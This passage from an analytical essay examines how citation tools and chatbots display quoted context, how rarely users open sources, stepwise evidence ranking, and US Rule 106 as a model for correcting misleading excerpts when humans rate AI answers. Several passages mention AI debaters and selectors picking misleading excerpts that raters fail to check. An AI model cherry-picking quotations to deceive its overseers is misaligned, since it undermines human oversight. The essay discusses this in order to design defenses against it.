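
NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, shows the quoted text when the user hovers over a citation. Selecting the citation opens the source at that place, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*. If a source is very short, NotebookLM cites the whole document rather than a passage, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Clicking a citation in Adobe's AI Assistant also opens the source file, with the passage highlighted, and Adobe's *Review citations and source content* tells users to review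 the text around it.

Glean, which makes workplace search software, shows more context at the first step. Hovering over a citation displays the quoted words in blue within their paragraph, and a button expands the view to the source (Glean, *Deep-linked citations*). A user who hovered over the Station Road sentence would see the hedge immediately, but would have to click to see it in NotebookLM if the quotation was only that sentence.

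The scholarly database scite collects the passages in which papers cite one another. Tay writes in *Web of Science and Scholarcy adds citation context features with a twist* that scite defines a citation statement as the sentences surrounding a citation. Tay notes that some definitions of this context include only the citing sentence, while others add one to three sentences on each side or include the whole paragraph. The choice matters for criticism because most of it lay outside the citing sentence in Athar and Teufel's data.

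General chatbots mostly leave the context for the user to open. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined nine of them in July 2025. All nine placed clickable references in the text of the answer, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered. *When Should I Trust This?*, a design study from October 2026, showed people a similar layout as one of its examples, a chatbot in which clicking a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the cited page.

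### How often people open sources

Very few readers open a source when they have to click. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) uses four weeks of reading logs from English Wikipedia in spring 2019. Readers clicked through to a cited source on 0.29% of page views overall, 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Over the four weeks, 93% of the cited links received no clicks.

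Hovering was more common but still rare. Desktop readers held the cursor over a footnote number for more than a second on 1.4% of page views. Doing so opens a small panel that shows the source's title and publisher but none of its text.

Those who did click were probably looking for more information, not checking a claim. Among otherwise similar articles, the average click rate was 0.68% for short ones and 0.27% for long ones. When an article grew substantially between two periods, its click rate fell. Readers also favoured references about births, deaths and marriages. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people turn to sources mainly when the article doesn't tell them what they want to know.

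People check the sources of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, about as rarely. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

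The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues tracked only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and by then Google might have cited different pages. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for opening a cited source to be common.

People check references more often when asked to judge accuracy, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to the nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references to them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Many of the questions were general, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, so the students may have felt able to judge the answers from what they already knew.

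### Why raters may behave differently

Someone searching the web wants an answer and may have no reason to doubt it, while a paid rater's job is to find out whether the evidence supports the answer. When Zhang's participants had to judge whether articles were relevant, they opened the full article for 73% of their verdicts.

The rates also measure different things. A Wikipedia article may contain a hundred references, while a rater usually has one claim and a few excerpts. The study counted a page view as one event whether the reader clicked one reference or ten. A Wikipedia reader who clicks also leaves the site, often for a long document with no passage marked, whereas a rater's click could open a single paragraph in place.

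Piccardi and colleagues wanted to study readers, so they discarded all activity by logged-in users and by anyone who had edited an article during the study period. This removed the people who most resemble raters, since Wikipedia's editors maintain its references and presumably open sources far more often than readers do.

Still, paid raters won't necessarily open the context. Raters paid by the item earn less if they open every source, and the raters in *Pander Score* skimmed even texts that were already on the screen. Developers can easily log how often raters open the context, and should do so before relying on them to find errors that way.

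With the invented values from the model above, the share of errors raters catch depends heavily on how often they open the extra context. Suppose raters always see 25 words, which contain the correction for 30% of misleading excerpts, and can click to see 150 words, which contain it for 80%. If they notice every correction on the screen, and whether they click doesn't depend on how the excerpt looks, they catch 67% of the errors when they click 73% of the time, 36% when they click 12% of the time, and barely more than 30% when they click 1% of the time. A selector that favours excerpts nobody thinks to check would push all three figures down towards 30%.

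Ordinary users of a product, then, see little beyond the text that appears without a click. If a developer trains a system on verdicts from raters who read the full context but shows the public only the excerpt, they shouldn't assume that the public will catch what the raters caught.

### Evidence one sentence at a time

A stepwise display shows the most useful sentence first and lets the reader ask for another. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rank sentences by choosing the one with the clearest evidence about a claim, then the one that added most to it, and so on. One claim was that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes one sentence naming the band and another giving its home as Indianapolis, so a second sentence naming the band wouldn't help the reader.

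Perez and colleagues' greedy selectors also add one sentence at a time, but they choose sentences to convince a judge of an assigned answer. Alt and colleagues instead prompt for the clearest evidence, whether it supports or refutes the claim. A stepwise display is therefore only as fair as its ranking, and a developer shouldn't leave the ranking to the system whose answer is under review.

Alt and colleagues tested the stepwise display with five computer science students, using 100 claims from fact-checking datasets. Each student judged 20 claims with the stepwise display and 20 others with a fixed set of sentences that a language model had selected. They saw the fixed set all at once and couldn't ask for more sentences.

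| | One sentence at a time | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

Students who revealed the evidence in steps read about a third less and gave more correct verdicts. At 20 words a sentence, reading would take about 12 seconds instead of 19. They also stopped at sensible points, since the claims required 1.88 sentences on average.

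Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from fewer undecided verdicts. The fixed sets often lacked something the students needed, and only the stepwise display let them get it. The experiment can't separate the benefit of a good order from that of being able to see more, so a fixed set with a button for further sentences might have done as well. With five participants and 100 verdicts per display, the percentages are uncertain.

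The ranking worked best on simple claims. Alt and colleagues scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means the reader reads no unnecessary sentences and 0.5 means the reader reads one. GPT-4o scored 0.94 on claims that one sentence could settle, but 0.51 on claims that needed three or more.

A bigger problem for checking quotations is the assumption that a reader can safely stop once the evidence seems sufficient. This was reasonable for these datasets, because the evidence sentences made sense alone and, in the samples the researchers inspected, didn't contradict one another. But it fails for the Station Road claim, because Pettifer's sentence about the one-third drop seems sufficient, and a reader would approve the claim before reaching the hedge.

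A developer could adapt the design to rank sentences by how much they would change the verdict. The rater could approve the claim only after seeing the excerpt and then the sentence most likely to undermine it. This would usually add about five seconds of reading. The software would have to recognise corrections, which the AI judges in Fox and colleagues' study often failed to do.

### A court rule that sets the window by need

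US federal courts use a fairness test rather than a fixed length to decide how much context a misleading excerpt needs. Under Rule 106 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), when one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other side may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be ...".

Temple Law School's *Rule 106* explains the idea with a film review that reads "nothing about this film is excellent" and an advertisement that quotes only "excellent". The rule's drafters give a more serious example in their note on a 2023 amendment, reprinted by Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023) in *Evidence*. A murder defendant admits to having owned the weapon, but says in the same statement that he sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution introduces only the admission, the defence can require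 the prosecution to introduce the rest.

Applying the rule to Pettifer's report would add seven words to the Mill Road excerpt, the next sentence to the Station Road excerpt, and the two sentences of disavowal to the line about brighter lamps. These additions total 58 words, or about 15 seconds of reading. Reading the full section with each of the three excerpts would take about 1 minute 45 seconds.

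The rule admits an omitted part of a statement only if the first side created a false impression of the statement and the omitted part corrects it. According to the drafters' note, contradicting the excerpt isn't enough. For example, a defendant who denied guilt and later confessed can't have the denial admitted just because the prosecution introduced the confession.

By the same reasoning, the rule wouldn't add a failed replication to a quotation that correctly reports the original study, so it wouldn't prevent the cherry-picking that worried Menick and colleagues.

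The correction should also come promptly. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 106 Commentary* quotes the original drafters' two reasons for the rule. Words taken out of context create a misleading impression, and repairing it later in the trial may not work. Judges can still allow a later correction. In a rating task, the equivalent would be to display the missing words beside the excerpt rather than in an opponent's next turn.

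Before the 2023 amendment, courts disagreed about whether the side that created a false impression could keep the correction out by objecting that it was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof. The amended rule overrides that objection. In AI debates that limit how much each side may quote, the honest side must use some of its own allowance to correct a misleading quotation. A designer could exempt these corrections from the limit, or count them against the side that cut the quotation short.

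Rule 106 depends on an opponent who knows the full statement and a judge who decides what fairness requires. The narrow test that Capra and colleagues describe also prevents the opponent from burying an excerpt under pages of loosely related text. A lone rater reading an AI answer has no such opponent or judge. A developer could have one model request the missing text and another rule on the request, but the rater would never see a correction that the first model overlooked.
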